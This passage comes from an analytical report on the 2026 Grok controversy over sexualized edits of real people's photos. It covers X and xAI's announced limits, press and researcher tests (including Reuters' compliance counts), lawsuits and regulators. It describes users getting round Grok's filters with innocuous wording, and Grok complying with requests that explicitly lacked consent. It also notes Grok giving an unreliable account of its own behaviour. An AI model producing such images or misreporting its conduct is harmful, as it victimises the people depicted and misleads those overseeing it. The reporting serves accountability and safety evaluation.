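Musk's first public reactions were jokes. Within hours of the New Year note, he reposted a Grok picture of a SpaceX rocket in a bikini, and on 2 January he shared one of a toaster in a bikini, Gizmodo reported. He wrote that he "couldn't stop laughing about this one", according to The Free Press Journal. When a writer who covers AI remarked that Grok's viral image moment was a little different from "the Ghibli one", the 2025 craze for ChatGPT pictures in the style of a Japanese animation studio, Musk replied, "Way funnier." Dupré (2026) recalled in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Musk also praised the jump in X's user growth.

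Musk may have been laughing only at the pictures of rockets and toasters, which many users shared as harmless fun. Gizmodo allowed that he might have missed the complaints about children. By the weekend, he knew enough to publicly threaten users over illegal content, but his reported comments still offered no apology to the people whose photographs those users had altered.

The next weekend, after British ministers stepped up threats to ban X, Musk claimed that critics "want any excuse for censorship". He also asked, "Why is the UK government so fascist?" According to the Irish Examiner's *Musk hits out at ‘fascist’ UK as row over Grok AI escalates*, he was responding to a chart of arrests over online posts, not directly to the dispute over Grok. Fortune (2026) described experts' concern that an investigation into illegal images could turn into a geopolitical fight over free speech. Musk's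 comments pushed it in that direction and did not address the complaint about the images.

Musk responded in part on 14 January, writing that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." NDTV's *Literally Zero* reports that he also said Grok makes images "only according to user requests" and is programmed to refuse illegal ones.

TechRadar objected that Musk was denying something nobody had alleged, since the complaint was about *sexualized* images of minors. That fairly describes the dispute over the public pictures on X, but the Internet Watch Foundation's report about the standalone app came closer to what he denied. CCDH's count of sexualized children did not require nudity, so both the count and Musk's denial could be true. Musk also spoke only about what he personally knew, which is a weaker claim than saying Grok had never made such an image.

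Around the same time, Musk challenged users to break Grok's image moderation, and several quickly did. He blamed lapses on "adversarial hacking", NPR reported. Of his reported statements that month, this came closest to conceding that the safeguards could fail, but he still blamed users. Hacking also does not explain the surge in images at New Year well, because Bouchaud found that people were then asking for them in plain words.

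Former employees' accounts are better evidence of what the companies knew than Musk's posts or Grok's. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reported that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children. The Post drew on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some anonymous. KEYT noted that The Information, a technology news site, had reported in November that X staff feared Grok's image generator could spread illegal or harmful pictures. These warnings were about a risk, so they don't disprove Musk's claim that he was unaware of particular images, but they make it hard to argue that nobody at X could have foreseen the January images.

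### Whether an apology came later

X Safety's 14 January statement promised technical limits on Grok, but the passages that Matthews (2026) and Conger and colleagues quote from it contain no apology. In July 2026, xAI sued a Grok user whom it accused of generating CSAM. Dupré describes the lawsuit as the first of its kind.

By November the company sounded much more serious. In the statement Silverman quotes, it responded to the states' lawsuits by calling sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and blaming the misuse on "bad actors". It said it had tightened Grok's protections after those people found ways to misuse the tool, which amounts to admitting that the earlier protections could be bypassed. It expressed no regret for releasing Grok with those earlier protections.

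## What did X Safety and xAI say they changed?

X announced three limits on Grok's image tools in January 2026. It let only paying subscribers make images through the Grok account, stopped the account from editing real people into revealing clothing, and geoblocked similar images where they are illegal. X did not mention standalone Grok, although xAI later told Canada's privacy regulator that it had tightened the limits there too.

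By November, the companies had also explicitly banned nudification in xAI's usage policy, restricted much of standalone Grok's image generation to paying users, and given some X users a way to stop the Grok account from editing their photos, but they had kept spicy mode.

### The January paywall

On Friday 9 January, the Grok account announced that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, Fortune). xAI dates the change to 8 January, according to *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's findings from an investigation under the country's privacy law for businesses.

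The announcement sounded broader than the change, because xAI had only stopped free users from asking the Grok account for pictures. The Verge (2026) found that they could still use the edit button on X's website, its equivalent in the mobile app, the Grok tab in X, and standalone Grok. The Privacy Commissioner found that clicking the edit button sent users to standalone Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and then post the result on X. The limit on the Grok account therefore didn't apply to the edit button.

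The argument for the paywall was that payment details make abusers easier to trace. X wrote on 14 January that the limit would help ensure that people who abuse the Grok account "can be held accountable". Henry Ajder, a British deepfakes expert, told Nolan that users can easily give false information or pay with temporary methods, and objected that this kind of safeguard helps find offenders only after they have made the image. Ashley St. Clair said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, so the paywall might not have stopped them. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said X had turned a feature that creates unlawful images "into a premium service".

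These are good objections, but the paywall probably did reduce the number of images, because most X users don't pay. The Record's *Elon Musk’s X says it will block Grok from making sexual images* reported that the creation of sexual images slowed but did not stop after the change.

xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that it made a second change on 8 January, stopping the Grok account from answering requests that would produce sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people. X did not announce such a block until six days later. The Telegraph had by then reported, on 13 January, that the account was censoring its responses to requests for bikini pictures.

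If the block worked from the 8th, X had a good answer to the British government's complaint on the 9th. Yet X's representative told Nolan only that the company was "looking into" the new restrictions. The first version of the block may have been weak, or the representative may not have known about it. AI Forensics found far fewer images of people in minimal attire by 13–14 January, but if xAI introduced the block and the paywall on the same day, that drop can't show which of them worked.

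### The 14 January statement, clause by clause

X Safety posted its fullest announcement on the evening of 14 January. Peters (2026) reproduced the main passages in The Verge article *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people*.

X first announced the edit block, saying that new technical measures would stop the Grok account from allowing "editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Users had been asking the account to put clothed people into bikinis, and news outlets took X to mean that it had stopped those edits, although the literal wording could refer to photographs of people already wearing bikinis. X said the restriction applied to everyone, including paying subscribers. It then restated the paywall and announced the geoblock.

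The rest of the post was about enforcement. X said it would remove posts containing CSAM or nonconsensual nudity, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators* quotes X as saying that it reports accounts "seeking Child Sexual Exploitation materials" to law enforcement "as necessary". X ended by describing the rapid evolution of generative AI as a challenge "across the entire industry", as quoted in SWGfL's *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal*. People can misuse other companies' image generators in the same way, but those generators lacked Grok's built-in audience.

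| Measure | Route X named | Who it binds | What X said it does | Where | What X did not mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit block | Grok account | All users, including subscribers | Stops edits of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis" | No place named, so presumably everywhere | **Standalone Grok**, Grok in X, the edit button, the API, sexual poses in ordinary clothes |
| Paywall | Grok account | Users who don't pay | Stops them making or editing any image | No place named | **Standalone Grok**, Grok in X, the edit button, the API |
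| Geoblock | Grok account and Grok in X | All users in certain places | Stops images of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" | "Jurisdictions where it's illegal" | **Standalone Grok**, the edit button, the API, a list of the jurisdictions |
| Removal | Posts on X | Anyone who posts | Takes down CSAM and nonconsensual nudity | No place named | **Images in standalone Grok**, pictures of adults in bikinis |
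| Reports to police | Accounts on X | People seeking child sexual exploitation material | Reports them "as necessary" | No place named | **Users of standalone Grok**, users who undress adults |

The edit block and the geoblock seem to overlap, and The Record could not tell which capability X had removed and which it had only geoblocked. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* offers a sensible reading, in which X blocked edits of existing photographs worldwide but blocked generating new pictures of real people only where that is illegal.

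Even on that reading, a user in a place with no law against bikini deepfakes could ask Grok in X to put a photographed stranger in a bikini without breaking the new rule. The same request to the Grok account would break it, but the edit block named only the account, and the geoblock wouldn't apply in that place. A subscriber there could also ask the account for a new picture of a celebrity in a bikini without supplying a photo.

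X was also ambiguous about which features were now behind a paywall. It wrote that "image creation and the ability to edit images via the Grok account" were now for subscribers. Engadget's *X says Grok will no longer edit images of real people* interpreted this as xAI moving all of Grok's image features behind the paywall. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* reported that a free account could still use the image generator through the Grok tab on X's website and mobile app, so X seems to have meant only image features used through the Grok account.

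xAI later described a broader change to the Privacy Commissioner. It said that on 14 January it extended the Grok account's block on sexualized deepfakes to Grok in X and standalone Grok, for all users. If so, the announcement undersold what the company had done, at a time when it had every reason to advertise a fix. Peters reported that colleagues could still make revealing images in the standalone app that evening. xAI may have introduced the filter gradually, or it may have worked badly. Either way, the public had only X's announcement to go on, and X did not promise there that standalone Grok would refuse anything.

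### How the measures work and how they can fail

The paywall is the simplest to build because the software only has to check whether an account has a subscription. The edit block is much harder because it requires determining whether a picture shows a real person. For uploaded photographs, the safest approach is to treat every lifelike face as real, but this would also block edits xAI wants to allow, since the company permits sexual images of invented adults. Telling real people from invented ones is unreliable because a good AI-generated portrait can look just like a photograph.

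When a user types a name without supplying a photo, the software can check the name against a list of public figures. This works reasonably well because an image generator can rarely draw a private person from a name alone. After the 14 January post, a subscriber asked the Grok account to put the post itself "in a bikini". The account produced a woman in a bikini who, according to Molla in *X says it’s stopping Grok from putting real people in bikinis*, did not appear to be real, and X had not promised to prevent such images.

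The software must also assess clothing. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that it filtered both requests and finished images, partly with classifiers that look for key words such as "child". Word filters are fast, but Riana Pfefferkorn told NPR that motivated users find substitutes for the words on a company's list. xAI said this happened in late December, when "adversarial users" chose seemingly innocuous terms. That can explain only part of the failure, because Bouchaud found plain wording.

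A classifier that examines the finished picture doesn't depend on the user's wording, but somebody has to decide whether difficult cases, such as a sports bra or an evening dress, count as "revealing". xAI could instead compare the new picture with the original and block any edit that removes clothing. That would catch more abuse, but it would also stop customers from virtually trying on a shop's swimwear. Neither test would catch an edit that left someone fully dressed and put them in a sexual pose.

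To enforce the geoblock, X has to work out where a user is. Websites usually estimate location from the user's IP address, sometimes along with account or phone settings. The estimate can be wrong for travelers and for anyone whose connection runs through another country.

X must also decide where the images are illegal, and it did not publish a list of those places. Britain was one of them, according to TechSpot (2026), and users there who tried to make such images got a message that Grok couldn't generate them. That week Britain was bringing into force a law against creating intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. Software can't detect consent, so X has to either block more than the law forbids or let some illegal images through.

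The geoblock's effect in the United States is less clear. The Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish nonconsensual "intimate" images. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* says people typically interpret that term to mean nude images. A geoblock based on that law wouldn't cover bikini pictures, so users in Virginia and Oregon may have seen little change.

Removal works best on images that a company already recognizes. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that it uses hash lists, including one from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organization that collects reports of child abuse imagery. A hash is a digital fingerprint that lets a company identify a known image without keeping a copy of it. A picture that Grok has just made isn't on any list until somebody finds it and adds its hash. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, supports a similar system called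 StopNCII, in which adults create hashes of intimate images of themselves for partner platforms to block, but they have to know about an image before they can do this.

X Corp. said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or NCII in response to reports from users in Canada. That number is small for a country where X claims about 8.8 million daily users, but it excludes posts that X found itself, and many bikini pictures may not have met X's definition of NCII.

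Reporting users to the police may deter some of them, but it comes after the harm, and the words "as necessary" let X decide when to report. X had already promised in early January to work with law enforcement against illegal content generally. Its specific commitment on 14 January covered only people seeking child sexual exploitation material.

### Changes to the written rules

X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner that it issued stricter internal guidelines to its safety staff on 16 and 22 January, but gave no details. On 27 January, X changed the public guidelines shown to British users. Duong (2026), in *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*, found seven new mentions of "content harmful to children" and a longer explanation of how X uses machine learning to enforce its rules. Duong, who works for a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, judged that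 part of the revision mainly updated the language without significantly changing the system.

The clearest rule change was to the acceptable use policy. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect in January 2025, prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and sexualizing children. It did not mention nudification, and a user could argue that a bikini picture isn't pornographic. The current version, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), took effect on 14 August 2026 and specifically prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons". It also prohibits altering someone's likeness to put them in "an intimate or sexual context", which would cover a sexual pose as well as a change of clothes.

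xAI added that ban before August. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026), from a service that archives companies' terms, shows the same wording in a copy captured on 12 July. When the Privacy Commissioner described the company's policy in June, the findings cited the older ban on pornographic likenesses and not the nudification clause. xAI may therefore have added the clause in the spring or early summer, months after the images that prompted it.

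The new clause appears under a heading about violating a person's privacy or right to publicity, so it may not apply to someone who has agreed to the edit. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, require users to promise that they have every permission needed to use a person's likeness, but xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that it had no process for checking this.

The acceptable use policy applies to consumers, developers and businesses, so it covers API customers, whom X had not mentioned in January. But under the October terms, X's own terms of service govern Grok in X. In April, after NBC reported on further images, X Safety separately said that X prohibits users from making "nonconsensual explicit deepfakes" and from "using our tools to undress real people", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.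 This was a rule for users, whereas in January X had said that the Grok account itself would not allow the edits.

In May, xAI published a procedure for victims, *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026). xAI promises to remove reported images within 48 hours and accepts reports from people without an account. The procedure covers real and AI-generated pictures of identifiable people in an intimate or sexual context. But images in standalone Grok are private unless the user shares a link, so a victim may have nothing to report until someone sends her a link.

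xAI doesn't appear to have announced any revision of the published system prompt, although Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* linked its instructions to the harmful images in January. The changes that xAI described to the Privacy Commissioner concerned filters, monitoring and access.

### Changes to the product

At the end of December, X users had no setting to stop others from editing their photos, according to Roboin's *How to prevent your images from being edited with Grok* (2025). In March, Social Media Today spotted such a setting in the upload menu, though X had not promoted it. Weatherbed (2026) tested the switch in X's iPhone app for The Verge and found that it only stopped people from tagging the Grok account in replies to request an edit. Other ways to edit a photo stayed open, as they had after the January measures. The uploader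 also has to turn the switch on, so it doesn't help people whose pictures someone else posts.

xAI later restricted standalone Grok too. According to the June findings, it told the Privacy Commissioner that it had banned free users from making images and videos in the Imagine tab and limited what they could make in the chat tab. It also said it had improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove or alter clothing, and that it was testing a system that considers the context of a request. The findings don't date each change, but xAI described them as recent, so free users of standalone Grok may have kept full access to Imagine for months after X limited the Grok account. In November, xAI said that classifiers check every prompt and every output.

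Spicy mode remained available after these changes. SpaceX still listed it as a feature in its May filing to investors, according to PC Gamer. Musk has defended treating real and imaginary people differently. IBTimes UK quotes him as writing that Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in R-rated films, and The Tatva reported that users could still make sexualized images of invented characters after X tightened its rules. This policy is coherent, and an invented adult can't be a victim of NCII, but it leaves in place a generator that can produce nudity, so protecting real people depends on filters telling them apart from imaginary ones. The October terms also include a warning about "sexual situations", but that passage concerns dialogue and is weak evidence about images.

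Age checks remained light, as far as the public record shows. In January, Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* found that Grok's website didn't check ages and that the app relied on the age users gave. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* reported that the British app asked for a year of birth before undressing a man in a photo. The October terms set a minimum age of 13, require parental permission for users under 18 and ask users to confirm that they are old enough. They also mention safeguards for minors "as required by applicable law", but don't specify them. Better age checks could keep teenagers away from adult features, but they wouldn't protect a child whose photo an adult uploads.

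The companies have published little about how well these changes work. The closest thing to a safety report that has come to light is a pair of internal privacy impact assessments, which the Privacy Commissioner described. X Corp.'s assessment covered only Aurora, an older image generator, until March 2026, when the company added Grok Imagine. In the update, X Corp. argued that what happened in December "evidences the effectiveness of this incident response protocol", although the companies took more than ten days to introduce the main technical limits. xAI's assessment rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk. xAI did not assess the Grok account separately, on the grounds that the account was just another way to reach existing features. That reasoning missed the account's main danger, which was that it published its pictures to everyone in the thread.

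In March, X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not say how many violations there had been, so outsiders cannot calculate how many remained. xAI provided no figures to show that its changes to standalone Grok had worked.

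## Did Grok still make such images after the changes?

Yes, Grok still made them in most of the published tests, although its account on X made far fewer than before. Reporters and researchers who tried standalone Grok or the Grok tab in X in late January 2026 could still get sexualized images of real people. Virginia ran the latest known test. The state says its investigators got inconsistent results shortly before it sued on 23 November, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026).

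Many of these results do not contradict X's 14 January statement. X had promised to stop certain edits through the Grok account and to block similar images in Grok in X only where they are illegal, but it had promised nothing about standalone Grok.

### The Grok account

The restrictions worked best on the public account. Conger and colleagues reported that the 8 January paywall significantly reduced the number of images. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22 percent of the account's images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterward. If those users had continued at the same pace, the paywall alone would have cut the account's output by about 78 percent.

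The share of images showing people in minimal attire also changed, falling from about half to below 10 percent by 13–14 January. The paywall could explain that drop only if free users had asked for such images much more often than paying ones. If the share among verified users was always 10 percent, for example, the share among free users would have to have been above 60 percent for the overall figure to reach half. A gap that wide is possible but would be odd, so xAI's filters probably caused part of the drop, unless the craze was already fading. Either way, the drop came before X's fullest announcement, so it isn't evidence of whether the measures announced there worked.

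The best evidence for the following week is a New York Times article from 22 January by Conger and colleagues. It reported that since the announcement, the Grok account had largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but had still made images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. X had promised to stop edits of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". That phrase arguably covers one-piece bathing suits, but it is less clear whether it covers leotards. A filter that looks mainly for bikinis would produce this pattern. A filter that compared how much clothing people wore before and after the edit would probably have caught both garments.

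The Times did not say how many requests it looked at, so "largely" could mean 80 percent or 99 percent. But this is the only route X had promised to block for everyone, and the block seems to have mostly worked.

### The Grok tab in X

Grok still made sexualized images of a real person when CBS News tested it on Monday 26 January. *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both the Grok tool for verified users on X and the free standalone app made such images of a CBS reporter, who had agreed to the test. Grok complied each time, whether CBS used the device's British connection or ones that appeared to come from Belgium and the United States.

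The British result contradicts the 14 January statement more clearly than any other press test because, according to TechSpot (2026), the geoblock on Grok in X covered Britain. The reporter's consent doesn't help X's case, because Grok replied that it did not know who was in the photograph or whether that person had agreed. It would presumably have treated a stranger's picture the same way.

It is hard to believe that X meant its geoblock to cover only "generating" new pictures and not editing uploaded ones, though it might argue this. British users could then still edit a colleague's photograph to show them in a bikini, even though they couldn't generate a new picture of a celebrity in one.

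The results from Belgium and the United States are weaker evidence that X broke its promise. X never published a list of the places it was blocking, and making the images in either country would break the promise only if X considered them illegal there. X may also have used information besides the internet connection to work out where CBS was, in which case the three tests were not really separate.

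Grok's explanation to CBS for complying was that it did not know who the person was, so it treated the request as "fictional/fun image editing". A chatbot's account of its own behavior is poor evidence of how its filters work, as the New Year apology showed. If Grok did follow that rule, the rule was backwards, because not knowing who is in a photograph is a reason for more caution.

The Verge tested the tab again around the start of February. A male reporter uploaded photographs of himself, and Grok removed clothing from them in the chat tab on X, in the standalone app and on the Grok website, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. All three were free, and the website did not require an account. Someone who uses the website without an account is much harder to identify, even though X had defended its paywall as a way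 to hold abusers accountable.

ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026), which summarized the Verge's findings, reported that Grok appeared to have stopped removing women's clothes in some cases. Most of the complaints in January had come from women, so xAI may have tuned its filters to those cases first. X's announcement referred to "real people" and did not distinguish between women and men.

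### Standalone Grok

Standalone Grok produced sexualized images on request in nearly every test that January. NBC News found that both standalone Grok and the Grok tab in X still did so after the paywall began on 8 January.

The 14 January announcement made little immediate difference. The Verge's staff made revealing images in the standalone Grok app that evening. The next day they could still edit photographs to undress people, and they put Musk in a bikini, Matthews (2026) reported for The Washington Times. Musk is presumably among the easiest people for xAI's software to recognize, so difficulty telling real faces from invented ones can't explain this failure.

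Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics told WIRED that Grok's website could still generate photorealistic nudity "in ways that Grok on X cannot", which suggests that the limits on X were having some effect. Bouchaud also uploaded a photograph to Grok Imagine and asked it to show the person in a bikini, and it did. The bikini test matters more for this dispute because xAI permits nudity when the adult is imaginary, so generating it does not in itself show that the protections for real people had failed.

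Guardian reporters used the standalone app to turn photographs of clothed, real women into sexualized video clips, then posted the clips on X with no sign of moderation, according to Diciu, writing for LBC, a British radio station. Images made in the private app could therefore reach the same audience as those from the public account. The apparent lack of moderation did not clearly break X's promise about removals, which covered CSAM and nonconsensual nudity but not adults in swimwear.

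These checks all came within days of the announcement, so some may have taken place while xAI was still rolling out the standalone filter it says it added on 14 January. But CBS was still getting these images from the free app twelve days later, and the Verge got them after that. By then, a filter that didn't work well is a much more convincing explanation than a slow rollout.

AI Forensics also analyzed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. The collection included deepfakes of political figures. It also included images of people the researchers suspected were minors, which they reported to French regulators and Point de Contact, a French organization that handles reports of child abuse material.

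Those last images are the most serious finding in any of these tests, but the 2,000 conversations don't show how common abuse was. Outsiders can normally see a standalone conversation only if the user has shared it, and users who do so may not be typical. Much of the sexual material could depict invented adults. Some of the images may also have been made before the restrictions, because 19 January is only the date of the analysis.

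Grok refused at least once. On 20 January, it declined Euronews' request for a sexual image, saying that xAI had added blocks on pictures of real people in revealing clothing and that users could not "reliably generate naked or half-naked images through Grok right now". AI Forensics, citing the same date, wrote that Grok could still be used to make sexualized images of individuals. The claim about reliability may be correct, but one refusal can't settle it.

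### What Reuters counted

Reuters' test was the most informative one by the press because it counted both successes and failures. It was published on 3 February 2026 in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*. Six men and three women in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and invented stories in which the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented.

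Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests from reporters for sexualized images, or 82 percent. On 27 and 28 January it complied with 29 of 43, or 67 percent, according to the Irish Examiner's version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*. None of the images showed full nudity or sex acts, which the reporters had not requested.

Grok complied less often in the second round, but Reuters could not tell whether this came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance, according to the longer text of *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* on LexisNexis. Chance is a real possibility with numbers this small. Across both rounds, Grok complied with 74 of 98 requests, or about 76 percent. If that was its true rate *p* throughout, the standard error of the difference between the two rounds is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)(1/55 +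 1/43), or about 9 percentage points. The observed gap of 14 points is about 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

The sample was small, but even in the second round, two weeks after the announcement, the 95 percent confidence interval for Grok's compliance rate runs from about 53 to 80 percent. At the low end of that range, Grok would still comply with about half of the requests.

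The reporters also gave Grok clear reasons to refuse. In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, they had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had told it that the images would be used to degrade that person. Reuters did not say how many of the ten refused requests carried the same warnings. If all ten had mentioned vulnerability, Grok would still have complied with 31 of 41 such requests, or 76 percent. The same calculation for degradation gives 17 of 27, or 63 percent.

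One of xAI's better excuses, that software can't detect consent, doesn't apply here. The user said in plain English that there was no consent, so a filter that checked only the text of the request could have blocked it.

Grok failed to produce the requested image in 24 cases over the two rounds. It replied that the request was inappropriate in only seven of them. In other cases it gave no response or a generic error, or it returned pictures of different people who were apparently AI-generated. Substituting an invented person protects the one in the photograph, but a user who gets an unexplained error may assume the software is broken and try again.

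Reuters then gave identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time, usually with a warning about nonconsensual content. So in January, three competitors were already using technology that could refuse these requests. The comparison doesn't show how many harmless edits those chatbots also refuse, a drawback xAI would have had to weigh. That drawback seems small in these cases, because very few harmless requests include a statement that the subject would be humiliated.

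Reuters distinguished the chatbot from the public X account, which it said was no longer producing the same flood of images. But it did not give separate counts for Grok in X and standalone Grok, or for Britain and the United States, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 74 images broke the geoblock. Six of the nine reporters were men, and a group made up mostly of women might have met more refusals if Grok had become stricter with pictures of women, as the Verge's test suggested.

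### The results by route

| Route | Test | Photographs | Result | Does it contradict the 14 January statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok account | Conger and colleagues, reported 22 January | Women, in requests to the account | Mostly ignored requests for bikinis; made images in leotards and one-piece bathing suits | Mostly no; the bathing suits arguably do |
| Grok in X | CBS News, 26 January; Britain, plus connections through Belgium and the US | Consenting reporter | Complied; sexualized | Yes for Britain; elsewhere it depends on local law |
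| Grok in X | The Verge, about 3 February, via Engadget | Male reporter's own | Complied; clothing removed | Depends on the country |
| Chatbot, app not specified | Reuters, 14–16 January; US and Britain | Nine reporters' own | 45 of 55; sexualized | Depends on the app and country |
| Chatbot, app not specified | Reuters, 27–28 January; US and Britain | Nine reporters' own | 29 of 43; sexualized | Depends on the app and country |
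| Standalone Grok | Bouchaud, by 15 January, via Matthews | An uploaded photograph | Complied; sexualized | No, X had not named this route |
| Standalone Grok | The Guardian, mid-January, via Diciu | Real women | Complied; sexualized clips, then posted on X | No, X had not named this route |
| Standalone Grok | CBS News, 26 January; same locations | Consenting reporter | Complied; sexualized | No, X had not named this route |
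| Standalone Grok | The Verge, about 3 February, via Engadget | Male reporter's own | Complied; clothing removed | No, X had not named this route |
| Chatbot, app not specified | Euronews, 20 January, via Desmarais | Request for a sexual image | Refused | No |
| Not specified | Virginia, shortly before 23 November, via Popular AI | Not specified | Inconsistent | Not clear |

For ethical reasons, several of these testers used photographs of people who had agreed to take part, so their images had no victims. The subjects' consent doesn't weaken the tests much, because Grok had no way to check for it. For the same ethical reasons, no reporter tried a photograph of a child, so the tests provide almost no evidence of how well Grok protected minors. A filter could be lax about adults in swimwear and strict about children, or it could be poor at judging age.

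In most of the later tests, the images appeared only on the tester's screen. Such private images also do a different kind of harm from the ones the Grok account posted publicly in early January, because the harm often starts when somebody shares them. The Guardian's test is the only one in the table that followed an image to the point of sharing.

### After February

January's tests are weak evidence about how Grok behaved in November. xAI says that between those months it tightened standalone Grok's filters and limited what free users could do. When the states sued, the company told Silverman that it keeps "testing and adjusting" its protections as abusers change tactics. Users have also shared workarounds, so a filter that worked one month might fail the next.

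There is little public evidence from after February. NBC News reported on further sexualized deepfakes in April. Images that users made are good evidence that some requests still succeeded, but without a count of the requests Grok refused, they can't show whether the filters had improved since Reuters' second round.

Virginia's test is much more recent, but the state is a party to a lawsuit, and "inconsistent" is a vague result. If the description is accurate, Grok had some kind of filter, but it didn't always work. Image generators start from random noise, so the same request can produce a different picture each time, and a filter that checks the finished pictures may block one and allow the next. xAI could also have been changing its filters during the investigation or running different versions for different accounts.

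An inconsistent safeguard is still a problem because people can keep repeating a blocked request. If Grok blocked a particular abusive request nine times out of ten, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one image. The chance of ten refusals in a row would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. A company could lower the chance of someone getting an image by suspending accounts after repeated refusals.

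### Outside apps and the Tennessee class action

None of these tests covered outside apps that send requests to Grok's image model. The main public evidence about those apps comes from *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp.*, a federal class action that teenagers from Tennessee filed against xAI in March 2026.

The plaintiffs are suing under the Trafficking Victims Protection Act and Masha's Law, which lets people who were sexually exploited as minors seek damages. They want a jury trial, a court order against the company, and damages for themselves and the rest of the class, according to Top Class Actions (2026).

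FindLaw, describing what appears to be the same complaint, says the plaintiffs allege that xAI's permissive approach and lack of safeguards encouraged people to make sexual images and videos with Grok, often through professional tools licensed to third-party companies. If that is true, limits on the Grok account would not have stopped people from making them through those tools. An outside company can add its own filter, but xAI chose which companies to license and could have made adequate filtering a condition of the license.

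Most of the evidence FindLaw mentions predates the January changes. It includes safety instructions xAI posted in November 2025 and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million images, which covered only the Grok account's posts on X. The suit supports the claim that limits on X could not protect everyone, but it is weak evidence about whether outside apps kept producing such images after 14 January.

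The plaintiffs' central argument is that any AI capable of sexualizing adults "cannot be prevented from creating CSAM of minors", according to Mother Jones' *Tennessee Teens Sue Elon Musk’s xAI Over Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026). The argument has some merit. A model that has learned to draw nude adults and knows what children look like may be able to combine the two, and a filter that has to judge age will sometimes be wrong about people near eighteen.

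The plaintiffs' claim that such images "cannot be prevented" is very strong, and an imperfect filter can still stop most attempts. If they are right, the only complete remedy is a model that makes no sexual images, which would end spicy mode. Otherwise, xAI could keep the mode but would need much better filters.

On 9 July, Michigan Public (2026) reported that a class action against the company had added a plaintiff called Jane Doe 4, a woman in her twenties from Wyoming. This is probably the Tennessee suit, since that one began with three plaintiffs. Jane Doe 4 alleges that her stepfather used Grok to generate about 7,000 sexually explicit images. The plaintiffs also allege that the company did not adequately report suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which federal law requires it to do.

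If she can prove that seven thousand images came from a single user, that would suggest that nobody was monitoring the account or that the monitoring didn't work. Any filter will miss an occasional image, and a company can plausibly say that it did not notice one. However, it is unclear from the allegation as reported how many of the images came after the January restrictions.

The plaintiffs are asking for more effective guardrails as well as money. Mother Jones noted that Musk and his company did not respond to The Washington Post's questions about the suit in March. No ruling on the allegations appears to be public. KQED reported that the company asked Judge P. Casey Pitts this summer to pause what seems to be a separate federal case, whose plaintiffs include a South Carolina woman, while related criminal cases continue. A pause could delay the exchange of evidence, including any internal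 records of which filters were running and when.

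## What did regulators make of the changes before the states sued?

Regulators generally treated X's changes as progress, but not as a solution. On 23 January 2026, nine days after X's fullest announcement, 35 US attorneys general, including Virginia's and Oregon's, told xAI to do more. California had sent its own demand a week earlier.

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, then restored access after X gave assurances about its safeguards. British and European Union regulators opened formal investigations, but neither appears to have issued a decision or a fine over Grok by early December.

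### The letter from 35 attorneys general

The coalition included Democrats and Republicans from 31 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Some of them had recently met with xAI to hear how it was preventing and removing nonconsensual intimate imagery. They appreciated the meeting but still doubted that the company had solved the problem, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*.

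The attorneys general accepted that xAI's measures seemed to have reduced the number of images. They wanted assurances that the safeguards were also "effective, durable, and consistently enforced", as the Washington State Office of the Attorney General put it. A drop in volume doesn't establish that, since a company can easily loosen its filters later.

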